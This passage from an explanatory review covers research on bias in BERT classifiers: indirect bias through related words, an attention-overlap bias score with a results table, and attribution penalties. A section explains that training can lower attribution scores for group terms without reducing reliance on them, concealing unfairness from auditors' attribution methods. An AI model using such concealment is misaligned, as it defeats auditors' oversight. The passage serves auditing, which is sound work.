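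*The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports an attempt to find the neurons that language models need for reasoning. The effects of single neurons cancelled out, so the method could not locate importance in groups smaller than about 100 neurons. It also could not separate importance for reasoning from importance in general. If reliance on group terms is equally spread out, contrasting two sets of scores will not isolate it. In one test, pruning destroyed reasoning accuracy but barely changed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, so a check on Wikipedia articles could miss serious damage.

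### From "Muslim" to "quran"

A model that stops using a group term can rely on related words instead. *Discovering and Mitigating Indirect Bias in Attention-Based Model Explanations*, an anonymous conference submission, calls this indirect bias. In its example, a classifier no longer reacts to "Muslim" but flags the sentence "people who bomb are not always the follower of quran" because of "quran".

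To measure indirect bias, the study trains a second BERT to predict the protected attribute, such as the gender of a review's author. The study then takes the words with the most attention in each model and divides the number of words in both sets by the number in at least one. Repeating this for different cut-offs gives a curve, and the area under it is the bias score.

The study compared ordinary training with adversarial debiasing, in which an adversary tries to infer gender from the classifier's predictions. It then penalised similarity between the two models' attention matrices. The outcome gap is the difference in how often the model predicts a given class for men and for women.

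| Data and training | Accuracy | Outcome gap | Indirect bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews, ordinary | 0.936 | 0.194 | 0.775 |
| Book reviews, adversarial | 0.762 | 0.074 | 0.727 |
| Book reviews, adversarial and attention penalty | 0.724 | 0.082 | 0.554 |
| Toxic comments, ordinary | 0.843 | 0.192 | 0.740 |
| Toxic comments, adversarial | 0.792 | 0.030 | 0.712 |
| Toxic comments, adversarial and attention penalty | 0.761 | 0.033 | 0.590 |

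Adversarial training removed most of the outcome gap but barely changed the indirect bias score. The attention penalty lowered that score, but it reduced accuracy by another three to four points and did not narrow the outcome gap any further.

The study treats a score near 0.5 as a sign of little indirect bias, but two models that chose words at random would average about 0.39. Scores can also be high for reasons unrelated to bias, since both models are versions of BERT and may attend to the same punctuation. More importantly, the study never penalised an identity term to see which words gained attribution. It shows that equal outcomes can coexist with attention on gendered context, which is weaker evidence than an observed shift in attribution from "Muslim" to "quran".

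When Cai and colleagues penalised a few words, including "muslims" and "islam", attributions for the unpenalised words "muslim" and "islamic" also fell, rather than rising. The effect was weaker for words with less similar embeddings, such as "race". In their main experiment, attributions for words that were on the manual list but not penalised, such as "homosexual", fell by more than half.

A penalty may therefore spread to near-synonyms without reaching words that are associated with a group but have a different meaning. A developer has to test whether "quran" behaves more like "islamic" or "race" in each model, for instance by replacing "quran" with "bible" and comparing the predictions.

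### A lower score without less dependence

Penalising a word's attribution score trains the model to lower that score, which can happen without the model relying less on the word. As the earlier examples showed, a word can affect a prediction through paths that an attribution method does not measure. Dimanov and colleagues showed that modifying a model can conceal its unfairness from many popular attribution methods at once. Low attribution scores for group terms are therefore weak evidence of fairness if the developer trained the model to produce them.

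Wang and colleagues checked whether their penalties had made bias harder to detect. They again correlated sensitive-token reliance with individual unfairness, this time in the BERT models they had trained to reduce individual unfairness for race. Occlusion and the L2 versions of the gradient, Gradient×Input and DeepLift still detected bias. Attention-based scores became much less useful, especially in models trained with an attention penalty. Integrated Gradients also detected less bias after training with gradient-based penalties.

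This is encouraging, but it covers only models selected for low individual unfairness on the validation data. A model that still relied on the penalised words while giving them low scores would probably have failed that selection, so the test may have excluded the cases that matter most. Correlation also doesn't depend on the overall size of the scores. If a penalty divides every score by ten, the correlation stays the same, but an auditor who flags scores above a fixed threshold will miss most of the biased predictions.

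This check did not include LRP either. Since LRP resembles Gradient×Input, a penalty on Gradient×Input might lower LRP scores too, and agreement between the two methods would then not be good evidence that the bias is gone. An auditor should find out which attribution the developer penalised, use a different kind of attribution, and swap the group terms to see whether the predictions change.
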